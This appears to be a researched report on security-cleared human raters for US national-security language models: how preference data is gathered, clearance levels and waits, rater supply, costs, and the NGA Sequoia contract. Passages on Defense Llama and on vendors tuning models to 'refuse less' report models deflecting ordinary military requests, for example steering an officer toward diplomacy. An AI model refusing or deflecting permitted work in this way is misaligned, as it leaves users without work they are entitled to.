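# Security-Cleared Raters for National-Security AI Models: Scarcity, Composition and Effects

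## What raters do in training, and why some need a clearance

A cleared rater is a person with a government security clearance who labels data, compares an AI model's outputs or writes example answers for training or testing. Makers of commercial chatbots need the same kind of work and can hire nearly anyone to do it, from students to physicians paid by the hour. Defence and intelligence agencies often can't, because only people the government has vetted may read secret prompts or documents. This restriction shrinks the rater pool, which is the group of people whose judgments go into one model's training or test data. Most public information on the subject comes from the United States, where the Pentagon has spent much of 2026 putting commercial language models onto its classified networks.

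### How human judgment enters a model

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore have people write prompts with good answers, then train the model to produce similar answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

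Writing a good answer takes longer than judging one, and a task such as summarising a report has many good answers. So in the next step the model generates two answers to one prompt, and a rater records which is better. A collection of these records is called preference data.

Even a large team could not read every answer that a model produces during training, so developers use the preference data to train a second model, the reward model, which gives higher scores to the sort of answer that raters chose. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the main model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the main model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring answers more likely. Raters do not need to take part in this stage, but their choices can still affect training months after they made them.

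Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs. In mathematics and programming, automatic checks have now replaced much of the raters' work, because software can verify a proof or run the code. Nobody has a comparable check for whether an intelligence summary conveys the right amount of doubt.

Before a model is released, people test it by writing questions, grading its answers and trying to provoke bad behaviour. Developers keep the test items out of the training data so that the results measure ability rather than memory. Testers do not change the model's weights, but a bad result can lead developers to train the model further or stop an agency from using it.

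### One comparison, from prompt to record

In an invented example, an analyst asks a model for a 100-word summary of three reports on a foreign naval base. The reports are a satellite image showing two supply ships at the pier, an intercepted phone call in which a harbour official mentions fuel "for Thursday", and a local newspaper item about road closures near the port.

The model produces two summaries. According to Summary A, the squadron will sail on Thursday. According to Summary B, it will likely leave this week, but that judgment rests mainly on one phone call, and the ships in the image could equally be there for routine resupply. The rater's written guide rewards clear statements of confidence, so the rater marks B as much better.

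The software then saves a record containing the prompt, the three reports, both summaries, the choice and its strength, a code number for the rater, the date, the version of the guide and a classification marking. Training on that record pushes the reward model to score B above A. The calculation usually uses only the texts and the choice, not the rater's reason. Over thousands of such records, the model may learn the wrong pattern. If raters nearly always pick the more cautious summary, for example, the finished model may hedge where the evidence is solid. Another rater, who had recently worked briefing commanders who want a straight answer, might have picked A.

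### Levels, compartments and need-to-know

The United States sorts classified information by the harm its disclosure could do. The levels are Confidential (damage to national security), Secret (serious damage) and Top Secret (exceptionally grave damage). A person's clearance sets the highest level they may see.

A Top Secret clearance does not give access to everything classified at that level. Intelligence agencies restrict some material further by programme, as Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), and admit people to each compartment separately. TS/SCI is the usual shorthand for a Top Secret clearance with access to such material. Even a person with the right clearance may see a document only if the job requires it, a rule known as need-to-know. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs a data company, gives the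 example of an analyst who works on Iraq and so has no reason to read reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology.

In the naval example, the newspaper item is public, the satellite report might be Secret, and the phone call would probably be in a compartment because it reveals whose phone the government can listen to. The saved record has to carry the marking of its most sensitive part. A rater with a Top Secret clearance but no access to that compartment could not do the comparison, even if he or she were an expert on that navy.

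### Five things that force a rater to be cleared

Any one of five parts of a rating task can be enough to impose the requirement.

The prompt is the most obvious place to find sensitive information. A question such as "which of these radar sites went quiet last night?" may disclose what an agency is watching, even before anyone answers it. Source documents are the next most obvious, and they make the naval example sensitive.

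A model's output can be classified even when the prompt and sources are not. Officials may classify a compilation of individually harmless facts if the combination reveals something new, and language models are good at combining facts. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, because US law treats weapon design information as classified from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. So a tester who asks an ordinary commercial model how to build a nuclear bomb may need a clearance to judge whether the answer is right.

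The written specification, which is the guide to what raters should reward or the answer key for a test, can also trigger the need for a clearance. A rule such as "mark down any summary that mentions sensor X" reveals that sensor X exists. The last trigger is the network. If the agency's copy of the model runs only in a classified enclave (an accredited, isolated computing environment for storing and processing classified data), raters will normally need a clearance to use it, even when everything in the task is unclassified.

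Some of these requirements are probably mistakes. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg complained in a memo of "incorrect classifications that burden our national security systems" and ordered a pilot of AI-aided classification tools, with a first limited capability due within 180 days. According to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, the Air Force had already acknowledged high error rates and frequent overclassification in an August notice to industry. If documents in general are overclassified, those in rating tasks presumably are too, though nobody appears to have measured how much rating work this closes to uncleared people.

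### Reading secrets and learning them

A model can work with classified documents without being trained on them. German describes the usual arrangement, retrieval-augmented generation. The agency keeps its documents in a secure library. When an analyst asks a question, software finds the relevant passages and passes them to a commercial model on secure servers, which uses them to write an answer. Operators often set these systems to erase the questions and answers when the session ends. The model's weights don't change, so an analyst whose library holds only Iraq files cannot get China files from the model.

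Training on the documents changes the model's weights, so it may answer better without being given the documents, but the right prompt may also extract what it learned. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another former CIA analyst, called this "kind of a Catch-22" because a model that has learned enough to be useful has also learned too much.

If a model will read classified documents but not be trained on them, uncleared people can do all the fine-tuning and comparisons using public or invented documents. The agency then needs cleared people to check how the model performs on classified ones. Once developers have trained a model on classified data, any of its outputs might contain some of that data, so the agency would have reason to require clearances for everyone who rates the model, whatever the prompt. This is an inference from how classification works,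 and no agency has published such a rule for language models.

Until this year, public evidence suggested that AI companies' models read classified data but were not trained on it. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing a US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure facilities in which AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* says a copy of the model would be trained in an accredited data centre. The government would keep ownership of the data, and company staff with the appropriate clearance would see it only in rare cases. The Pentagon would first try the method on unclassified material such as commercial satellite imagery. Earlier known contracts for training on classified data had covered older computer-vision models.

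Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that one model serving the whole Defense Department could give people information above their clearance, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. Separate models for separate compartments would contain this risk but split an already small group of raters among them.

The plan leaves open who the raters would be, and neither The Decoder nor Engadget reported it. If company staff rarely see the data, someone else has to write the example answers and compare the outputs, which suggests serving officers, civilian analysts or cleared contractors. As of early October 2026, there appears to be no confirmation that such training has begun.

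### Commercial models on Secret and higher networks

Deployment has moved faster. On 1 May 2026 the War Department, the administration's name for the Defense Department, announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Four are relevant here as model developers: OpenAI, Google, the startup Reflection, and SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI. The others are the chipmaker NVIDIA and the cloud providers Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Level 6 covers Secret data, while Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Some firms were already under contract that day, while others were still settling details. The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available.

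These agreements are for running models, and a model can run on a Secret network without being trained there. Testing it there does bring in the network trigger, and there are now more models to test. Anthropic, whose Claude was already in use on classified networks, is missing from the list. It had insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, which Anthropic is contesting in court. Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He expected to finish by the end of the month, and called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake.

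Using several suppliers may well be safer than relying on one, but switching probably takes up cleared people's time. An agency can reuse old test questions on a new model, though people must still grade the answers that software cannot. Comparisons between two of the old model's outputs are also less useful for finding the new model's faults. The number of hours the migration took is not public.

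Contracts released in September 2026 partly show how government knowledge reaches the developers. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of documents, much of their text redacted, that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. Under agreements from July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI could receive "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases" and briefings on missions and threats, and the Pentagon hoped for "iterative refinement" of the models in areas such as intelligence analysis. A benchmark dataset contains test items and a grading standard, which reflects someone's judgment of what makes a good answer. The contracts do not show that the companies trained on any of this material. A February 2026 amendment also provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside military units and help staff use the system.

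### What developers have disclosed

Anthropic wrote in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) that it built these models on "direct feedback from our government customers" and that agencies at the highest level of national security were already using them. A person familiar with the product said it was used in top secret environments, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025). "Feedback" could mean thousands of recorded comparisons, or it could equally mean a list of complaints from a meeting, which engineers then turned into training examples without showing anyone classified information.

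Scale AI, a data-labelling company, has been more specific about Defense Llama, its adaptation of Meta's open Llama model. Tadross, who led the work at Scale, told DefenseScoop (2024) that an officer who asks for help with a military exercise and is advised to seek a diplomatic solution will slam the laptop shut. His team fine-tuned the model on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy, and used reinforcement learning from human feedback to set its tone. According to Scale's *Defense Llama*, the aim was to match the writing style of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense*, Scale credits "data generated from our experts". Much military doctrine and nearly all humanitarian law is public, so uncleared experts could have done a large part of this work, but it is unknown whether they did.

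Fewer refusals are a selling point for both products. TechRadar reported that Anthropic had modified Claude Gov to "refuse less" when it handles classified data. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had released a version of OpenAI's contract with a clause asking for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that this was a draft and that it had rejected the language. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Preference data can directly shift how often a model refuses, because the model learns to refuse less if raters mark refusals as the worse output. It is not public whether cleared people made those judgments for any of the three companies.

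Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI in February as saying that "cleared OpenAI personnel are in the loop" under its Pentagon agreement. That could describe staff who monitor the system after deployment, and it is not evidence that they rate outputs for training. On the unclassified side, Fortune reported in September that OpenAI will not train its models on data from ChatGPT Mil, the version on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. This excludes a large source of ratings, since more than 1.3 million people had used the platform by May. Ratings that users give ChatGPT Mil there should not end up in OpenAI's preference data.

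Agencies can also do the tuning themselves. Defense One (2026) reported in March that startups now sell "secure fine-tuning" of open models for classified settings. An agency that takes this route could use its own analysts as raters without disclosing it. The *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) from Senator Warren's office complained in July that the Defense Department had released "no meaningful information" about the guardrails in its AI contracts. Even less is public about rating work. Neither Anthropic nor Scale is known to have published how many people rated its government models, how many held clearances and at what level, what the written guide told them to reward, or how often they disagreed.

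## How many people can do the work, and how long clearing more takes

Cleared raters can be scarce even though millions of Americans have a security clearance. The cleared population is an upper limit on the number of raters, and a rough estimate can start from there.

### From millions of clearances to a few raters

The US government counts cleared people in two ways. A person is "eligible" once an agency has vetted and approved them to see classified material, and "in access" while they hold a post that uses that approval. A Navy analyst who leaves to teach history stops being in access on her last day, but she can remain eligible for some time.

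The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*, from the Performance Accountability Council, the body of senior officials that oversees vetting reform, charts how many people are eligible for access and how many are in access. ClearanceJobs, a job site for cleared workers, puts the eligible total on that chart at roughly 5.5 million in early fiscal 2026, which began on 1 October 2025. The total was about 4.6 million in fiscal 2021. Only 2.2 to 2.4 million people are in access, and that number has barely changed for several years, so nearly all the growth has been in people who aren't using their clearance.

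The 5.5 million figure covers only the War Department, and it leaves out four of the department's own intelligence agencies: the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency, the National Reconnaissance Office and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Many of the best raters for an intelligence model presumably work at those four or at the CIA. But the figure does include people who have left their jobs and are still eligible.

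Official headcounts are also generally unreliable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked 28 statistics on the number of cleared people at seven agencies in the spring of 2024. According to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), 14 were inaccurate and another 10 incomplete. Nine of the 14 were off by 50% or more. It is unclear whether the same errors affect the council's chart, but the second digit of its figures should not be relied on.

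There appear to be no current public figures on how many of the people in access are cleared for Top Secret, SCI or a given compartment. The council does not split its total that way, and agencies have an obvious reason not to publish the size of a compartment. Any estimate of a specialist pool therefore rests on guesses. The table below gives one such estimate for the naval base example, which requires access to the phone call's compartment and knowledge of that navy. Each share applies to the people left in the row above.

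| Requirement | Share who meet it | People left | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | – | 5,500,000 | Documented |
| In access | 42% | 2,300,000 | Documented (midpoint) |
| Top Secret | 40% | 920,000 | Assumed |
| SCI | 60% | 552,000 | Assumed |
| In the right compartment | 2% | about 11,000 | Assumed |
| Knows that navy | 5% | about 550 | Assumed |
| Works near an accredited site that runs the model | 50% | about 280 | Assumed |
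| Has a boss who can spare them for rating | 10% | about 28 | Assumed |

If each of the 28 raters works four hours a week and takes ten minutes per comparison, together they produce 672 comparisons a week. If the agency wants three raters to judge every pair, so that one person's mistake or quirk doesn't decide the result, a set of 10,000 pairs takes about 45 weeks.

The estimate of 28 people depends on six assumed shares, all of them guesses. Multiplying each share by 1.5 would raise the estimate to more than 300, and dividing each by 1.5 would lower it to two or three. The 5% for subject knowledge is probably the least reliable share, because agencies admit people to a compartment for a reason, and many of those people will know the subject. If half of them did, the last row would show about 280.

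If an easier task requires only a Secret clearance, with no compartment, and one cleared person in 20 understands it, the same guesses about sites and spare time leave more than 5,000 possible raters. Raters become scarce when the agency needs a particular compartment and a rare kind of knowledge, not just a clearance.

### How long a new clearance takes

An agency short of raters can have more people cleared. In the first phase, initiation, the applicant fills in a long form and gives fingerprints. Investigators then look into the applicant's background, and in the last phase, adjudication, an official decides whether to approve the applicant. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95% of federal background investigations.

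Agencies took an average of 206 days to complete the fastest 90% of initial Top Secret cases in the second quarter of fiscal 2025, against a goal of 114. This is the most frequently cited figure, and it comes from Czyz's GAO testimony, *Personnel Vetting* (2026). Newer government-wide figures come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. Those for contractors come from DCSA, as reported in ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) and a later ClearanceJobs article.

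| Period | Who was waiting | Cases averaged | Top Secret (days) | Secret (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | Government-wide | Fastest 90% | 206 | 122 |
| July–September 2025 | Government-wide | Fastest 90% | 220 | 109 |
| October–December 2025 | Government-wide | Fastest 90% | 205 | 92 |
| October–December 2025 | Contractors | Fastest 90% | 227 | 156 |
| January–March 2026 | Government-wide | Fastest 90% | 148 | 85 |
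| April–June 2026 | Government-wide | Fastest 90%, projected | 146 | 82 |
| April–June 2026 | Contractors | All cases | 243 | 197 |

The government-wide rows combine soldiers, civil servants and contractors. Contractors alone wait longer, and their wait is the relevant one if the agency buys its rating from a data company. The last row is also measured differently, because officials began counting every case in the spring of 2026. For two decades before that, they reported only the fastest 90% of cases, which hid the worst delays.

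That switch makes it hard to tell whether contractors' waits are getting worse. ClearanceJobs describes them as still rising but warns that the old and new Top Secret figures aren't comparable. The council reported the investigation phase both ways for April to June, as 67 days for the fastest 90% of high-risk cases, the category that includes Top Secret, and 82 days for all of them. The 15-day difference is almost as large as the whole rise from 227 to 243 days, so the wait for a Top Secret clearance may not have lengthened.

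Some published times look much shorter because they cover only the investigation. In its report for January to March 2026, the Performance Accountability Council said Top Secret investigations were down to 57 days by the end of the quarter. Its next report gives 90 days for the same quarter, perhaps because the later figure averages all three months. Jones reports in *DCSA Processing Times*, a post for a rival job board, that the government-wide Secret figure for late 2025 went from 104 days in one report to 92 in the next without explanation.

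Older figures have a more serious fault. GAO found that DCSA's method understated the times given to Congress and the public from 2020 to 2024. DCSA was supposed to exclude the 10% of cases with the longest total times, then average each phase over the remaining cases. It also excluded the slowest 10% within each phase, which made every phase look shorter than it was. A case with a quick investigation and a very slow adjudication could count towards the investigation average but not the adjudication average. For one agency, the average initiation time was calculated as 28 days when it should have been 36.

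DCSA corrected the calculation method from the start of fiscal 2025. The government-wide Top Secret average rose from 183 days to 199 that quarter, so part of the increase may be due to the correction. GAO judged 191 of the 305 statistics it checked, or 63%, inaccurate or incomplete. The seven agencies were not a random sample, and the figure covers a single quarter in 2024, but those agencies report on more than 90% of all cleared people.

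If a company had submitted a new rater's clearance application on 1 May 2026, the day of the Pentagon's eight agreements, an average Top Secret case would end around 30 December, three months after the Pentagon's target date for replacing Anthropic's models. An agency that starts looking for raters only once it has a model to rate will often be too late for that model.

Few applicants are turned down. The head of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals told NISPPAC (2026), a federal committee on which officials and contractors discuss industrial security, that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. Sponsors presumably avoid putting forward people with obvious problems, and some candidates never apply, so this doesn't mean that 98% of the public would pass. DCSA also has the capacity to investigate a small group of specialists. It handled about 142,000 initial high-risk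 investigations in the year to March 2026 and could easily add ten experts on one navy, though someone would have to find those experts and they would then have to wait for clearance.

### What remains after the clearance

Even with a Top Secret clearance, a rater cannot see compartmented material until an agency nominates them for SCI and then formally briefs them, a step called indoctrination. At the NISPPAC meeting in March 2026, contractors complained that the military departments had gone more than a year without making progress on the slow nomination process. There seems to be no published average for this wait. An Air Force pilot scheme cut processing times by 60 to 80%, which a War Department official said recovered about $100 million a year in lost billable work. Savings that large suggest that many people already hold a clearance and are waiting to use it.

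Raters also need an accredited facility to work in. Industry representatives told the committee that accrediting one takes 12 to 18 months, longer than clearing the people who will work there. Getting computers authorised appears to be a smaller obstacle, since DCSA authorises contractors' classified systems in 64 days on average. A pilot programme in shared classified infrastructure lets small contractors and universities use a provider's accredited systems instead of building their own. Because rating needs little more than a desk and a connection to the model, shared infrastructure could help more than faster background checks.

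A company new to classified work also needs a facility clearance, which is the government's approval of the company, not its staff. According to National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101*, an agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company for a specific contract. DCSA aims to finish vetting 90% of these cases within 14 days of receiving the paperwork.

### Whether the shortage is a matching problem

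More than 3 million people on the council's chart are eligible but not in access. Lindy Kyzer of ClearanceJobs argues that the shortage of cleared workers is often a problem of matching people to posts, since these people have already passed an investigation and many have relevant experience. She proposes a "Clearance Ready Reserve" that would keep experienced people in touch with the system after they leave a cleared job, so agencies could find them and bring them back quickly. Her employer makes money from this kind of matching, which gives her an interest in the argument but doesn't make it wrong.

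Transfer times support her claim. When a vetted person moves to a new organisation within the War Department at the same level or lower, DCSA takes one or two days to accept the earlier decision, according to two successive reports from the Performance Accountability Council. A new contractor would wait about eight months for a Top Secret clearance. If the right person is among the 3 million, finding them is better than clearing someone new.

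The one or two days cover only acceptance of the old clearance, so the argument is weaker for specialist raters. They may still need a new SCI nomination, a briefing for the compartment and a place at an accredited site. Under the current reforms, someone who has been away from government for more than five years goes through initial vetting again. GAO reported in 2024 that there were no reliable data on how often agencies outside the War Department accept each other's clearances.

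Many of the 3 million may no longer be enrolled in the government's continuous automated checks, which replaced reinvestigations every few years. DCSA told contractors that industry's 984,000 enrolments made up about 25% of the total under the current version of these checks, ClearanceJobs reported. That implies about 3.9 million enrolments, well short of the 5.5 million people eligible. The two populations don't match exactly, so this is only suggestive, but some eligible people may need fresh checks before they can return. Contractors also complained that an unresolved alert can stop a person who is already working from moving to a new programme.

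In the illustrative table, putting every eligible person back in access would raise the final number from 28 to about 66 if the other shares stayed the same, but they probably wouldn't, because people who leave generally lose access to their compartments. The council attributes the recent growth to hiring in the uniformed military and federal law enforcement, which aren't obvious sources of experts on a foreign navy.

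A reserve might help more by adding rating hours than by adding people. The 28 people in the example have other jobs and can manage a total of 112 hours of rating a week. Ten retired specialists working 20 hours each would supply 200. Kyzer does not say who would pay the reserve's members or whether they would keep their access to compartments. Keeping access is crucial, because a retired analyst who has to wait months for a new SCI briefing would be of little use as a reserve.

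### Attempts to speed up vetting

The current reform programme, Trusted Workforce 2.0, began in 2018. Its leaders planned to finish by the end of fiscal 2026 but now expect to finish two years later. Czyz blames the slip partly on delays to the computer system for background investigations, which was originally due in 2019.

DCSA cut its backlog of pending investigations from about 259,000 in late fiscal 2024 to about 101,000 by March 2026. As it worked through the older cases, the average time for the fastest 90% of high-risk investigations fell from 157 days in the summer of 2025 to 67 in the spring of 2026. The backlog has since grown to 121,000 cases according to the Performance Accountability Council's main report for the quarter, or to more than 152,000 according to its supplement. The supplement attributes the rise to follow-up on alerts from the continuous checks and to a surge in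 requests from the military and other agencies.

DCSA told NISPPAC that clearing the investigation backlog had sent a large number of cases to adjudicators, who by March had a backlog of 3,000 Top Secret and 9,000 Secret cases. ClearanceJobs reported that in the following quarter, contractors' Top Secret cases took an average of 126 days to adjudicate, compared with 97 days to investigate.

Software already decides some easy cases. According to the Performance Accountability Council, a service called eVetting issued more than 102,000 favourable decisions during 2025 and saved an estimated 4.2 million days, or about 41 days a case. The rules the council has described cover Secret-level cases and moderate-risk public trust jobs, so they won't shorten the wait for a rater who needs TS/SCI.

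Agencies can also let people start work after early checks. The council estimates that about 80% of people going through vetting don't have to wait for the final decision, although only about half of agencies supplied data. Starting work doesn't by itself let them read secret files, but a future rater could use the time to learn the rating guide and practise on public documents, if the guide is unclassified.

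DCSA is now also trying AI. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an agency official who described using it "to make these little tiny decisions, and then bring that up to a human". The average contractor seeking a Top Secret clearance that quarter waited 243 days, so the headline can't describe the whole process. Even if AI cut the investigation to zero days, the other two phases would still take 146 days.

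## What cleared rating costs and who supplies it

The largest cost in cleared rating is usually the rater's time. An employer may also pay for an accredited room, the months a new hire spends waiting for a clearance, and someone to check material before it leaves the classified enclave. No agency or supplier appears to have published a price per comparison, so any estimate has to start from these costs.

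### Pay, rooms and waiting

Advertisements for cleared annotators (people who label data) list requirements but no pay. For these jobs, the clearance is harder to find than the skill. Enabled Intelligence advertised for a *TS-SCI Cleared Data Annotator*, for a project due to start in September 2024, who had to hold an active TS/SCI clearance and work at the company's office in Falls Church, Virginia, from Monday to Friday. A high-school diploma was desirable but not required. Figure Eight Federal, another labelling company, wants its annotators in St Louis to have a diploma, US citizenship and the ability to obtain a Secret clearance.

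The best public pay figures come from ClearanceJobs' *The 2026 Security Clearance Compensation Report* (2026), which surveyed cleared people about their total compensation. Respondents reported an average of $126,125 for 2025, nearly 6% more than the year before. The average was $107,439 for those with a Defense Department Secret clearance, $139,261 for those with TS/SCI, and $149,875 for those who had passed the broadest type of polygraph test.

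Half the respondents had senior posts and at least ten years' experience, so the overall average is probably too high for a novice who draws boxes around aircraft. Entry-level respondents averaged $73,213. The average for a senior intelligence analyst or linguist, who could judge the naval summaries in the earlier example, was $140,397. Pay also varied by location, averaging $138,748 in Virginia and $119,756 in Missouri.

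It is hard to say how much of this pay is due to the clearance. Employed respondents who no longer worked in a cleared post averaged $98,054, about $28,000 below the overall figure, but they may do different work or live in cheaper places. *What a Security Clearance Is Actually Worth*, a post on a rival job board, points out that federal wage data does not isolate a clearance premium.

An employer who paid someone the survey average through a contractor's typical 243-day wait for a Top Secret clearance would spend about $84,000 before getting any classified work. Enabled avoided this cost by requiring an active clearance in its advertisement. Observer's *This A.I. Startup Hiring Neurodivergent Workers Beats Scale AI* reports that the company also held off hiring until it had won its largest contract. Candidates waiting to hear if they had a job bore the cost of that delay until the chief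 executive, Peter Kant, called to ask if they could start on Tuesday.

There seem to be no public figures for what a rating project pays for an accredited room or for the review required before data leaves it. Both costs depend heavily on the project's size and design. A room costs about the same for five raters as for twenty, so larger projects pay less per rater. If the agency trains the model inside the enclave, the individual records may never need a release review.

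### A worked example

Suppose a rater earns the survey average of $126,125 and the employer spends the same amount again on the room, equipment, management and other overhead. The rater has 1,600 productive hours a year, after leave, training and meetings, and makes six comparisons an hour. The cost of one comparison is then:

(pay × overhead multiplier) ÷ (hours × comparisons per hour) = ($126,125 × 2) ÷ (1,600 × 6) = about $26

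A set of 50,000 comparisons costs about $1.3 million and takes 8,333 hours of work, or 5.2 person-years. Only the pay figure comes from a source. The other inputs are assumptions, and the table shows how the estimates change when those inputs vary.

| Case | Pay | Overhead multiplier | Comparisons an hour | Raters per pair | Cost per pair | Cost of 50,000 pairs | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
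| Entry-level annotator | $73,213 | 2 | 6 | 1 | $15 | $0.8m | 5.2 |
| Starting example | $126,125 | 2 | 6 | 1 | $26 | $1.3m | 5.2 |
| Three raters judge each pair | $126,125 | 2 | 6 | 3 | $79 | $3.9m | 15.6 |
| Senior analyst, long reports | $140,397 | 2 | 2 | 1 | $88 | $4.4m | 15.6 |
| Intelligence-agency clearance, all costs high | $165,063 | 3 | 2 | 3 | $464 | $23.2m | 46.9 |

Pay in the most expensive row is little more than twice that in the cheapest, but the cost per pair varies by a factor of 30. Most of the difference comes from how long a comparison takes and how many people judge each pair. An agency that wants to save money should therefore look at the design of the task before it looks at pay. For example, a rater can compare two paragraphs against a single source much faster than two ten-page assessments against 40 sources.

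The table leaves out the cost of waiting for clearances and of release review. If none of the raters in the starting example had a clearance when hired, and the employer paid them all for a 243-day wait, that would add about $440,000. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each record, at the same hourly cost as a rater, would add another $260,000. The total would be about $2 million, or $40 a comparison.

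Fixed costs also make each comparison more expensive in small projects. Suppose, as a pure guess, that a room costs $1 million a year more than the ordinary overhead covers. If a team of about five makes 50,000 comparisons a year there, the room adds $20 to the cost of each. If 100 people work there at the same rate, it adds about $1. This gives a large established supplier an advantage over a newcomer even when both pay their raters the same.

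Uncleared experts may not be much cheaper by the hour. In the starting example, a cleared rater costs about $158 an hour with overhead, and an uncleared specialist could charge the same. If the uncleared expert instead earned $98,054, the average for people no longer in cleared posts, a comparison would cost about $20 with the same overhead, saving roughly $290,000 on the whole set. But an uncleared expert can probably start next week, from home, whereas a cleared one may need a compartment briefing and a desk in an approved building.

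### Whether money or people run out first

For specialist work, the supply of qualified people is probably a tighter limit than money. The 28 naval specialists in the earlier illustration would need about 74 weeks to make 50,000 comparisons in their spare hours, or more than four years if each pair needed judgments from three of them. Doubling the whole budget would cost another $1.3 million, which is small compared with the contracts described below, but it wouldn't increase the number of experts on that navy.

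More money could get the existing experts to spend more time on rating. In the ClearanceJobs survey, 78% of respondents were at least somewhat likely to change jobs within a year, and 64% said higher pay would make them happier at work. A supplier could hire some of them away from their employers. But the government as a whole would gain little if they came from the office that watches the same navy, because they would be rating summaries instead of writing them. When an agency uses its own analysts, the AI budget may not account for the time they spend rating.

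For general labelling, by contrast, budgets and desks may well be tighter limits than the supply of people. According to Observer, Enabled doubled its workforce in the last week of October 2025 and doubled it again by early November. Clearances take longer than that to obtain, so the new hires either already had them or began on unclassified images. Either way, a company with a contract found people quickly.

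### Why few companies can compete

A company needs a sponsor to get a facility clearance, so a newcomer has trouble getting one without classified work, which is hard to win without a clearance. Finding out what an agency wants can also require classified access. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, publicly announced the competition for its Sequoia labelling contract but posted the full request for bids on a classified website, according to NGA (2024).

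Rules on past performance also favour established firms. *Scale AI, Inc. v. United States* (2026), a Court of Federal Claims ruling on a challenge to the Sequoia award, describes the bidding rules. Bidders could submit up to five recent contracts of similar size and complexity as evidence that they could do the job. NGA would rate a bidder with no record as neutral, which neither disqualified it nor earned it credit. A bidder could also use the record of a subcontractor that would do at least 25% of the work by price, which helps a small firm compete if it can get a large one to join its bid.

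Bidders also had to declare any foreign interests and pass a security check. Sequoia was a single-award contract, meaning agencies place all their orders under it with one company. Pentagon buyers have tried to open the market in other ways. Scale AI lists among its contracts a Defense Department agreement for preparing AI data, whose stated aim is to lower the barriers for companies new to government work. Scale itself is no longer new to that work. By 2023 it had more than 100 people on public-sector business, according to a Forbes profile.

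### The Sequoia contract

Sequoia is the best-documented large government labelling contract, though most of the work is simpler than comparing a language model's answers. Annotators mark objects such as aircraft and vehicles in satellite and aerial images so that computer-vision models can learn to find them. Whether an aircraft is in the picture has a right answer, even if it is hard to see, whereas two competent analysts can reasonably prefer different summaries. The main customer is Maven, the military programme that uses AI to analyse imagery and other sensor data. NGA also listed language processing among the uses, but there is no public sign that Sequoia produces preference data.

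The contract runs for three years with an option for four more and has a ceiling of $708 million, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract*. Agencies may order up to that amount but have not promised to spend it. Spread evenly over seven years, the ceiling would come to about $101 million a year, enough to pay for some 690 entry-level annotators at the doubled cost used above. The 50,000 comparisons in the starting example would use less than 0.2% of it. Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA's $708 million AI training contract* calls Sequoia the largest US government data-labelling project to date, citing NGA officials.

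NGA invited bids in September 2024 and chose Enabled Intelligence a year later. Enabled, founded in 2020, told Observer that it had more than 130 employees, 60% of them neurodivergent, a term that includes autistic people. It recruits partly through Melwood, a non-profit that trains people with disabilities (Melwood, 2025). More than 130 people have graduated from the two organisations' labelling boot camps, where they practise marking train tracks, vehicles and aircraft on satellite images. Melwood says Enabled's accuracy exceeds 95% and attributes this to workers' natural strengths, such as focus and spotting patterns. Melwood has an interest in saying so, and neither organisation seems to have published a test comparing these workers with others.

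Enabled beat Scale AI, which had labelled images for Maven for four years, and two other finalists that the court's opinion does not name. After the written bids, NGA judged all three rivals' plans for measuring and maintaining accuracy unacceptable. Scale alone also failed the security check, for reasons the opinion doesn't give. That left Enabled as the only company NGA could choose, but the contracting officer let Scale back in and allowed both companies to revise their bids. Scale then passed the security check, but NGA again found its accuracy plan unacceptable.

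The two suppliers in the accuracy dispute organised the same work differently. Scale required 70–75% accuracy from its initial labellers and 95% from the reviewers who corrected their labels. Enabled required 95% from its initial labellers, then had someone check every label. Judge Zachary Somers compared Scale's method to having A students correct the work of C students. He accepted that both methods might eventually reach 95%, but found it reasonable for NGA to consider Scale's riskier.

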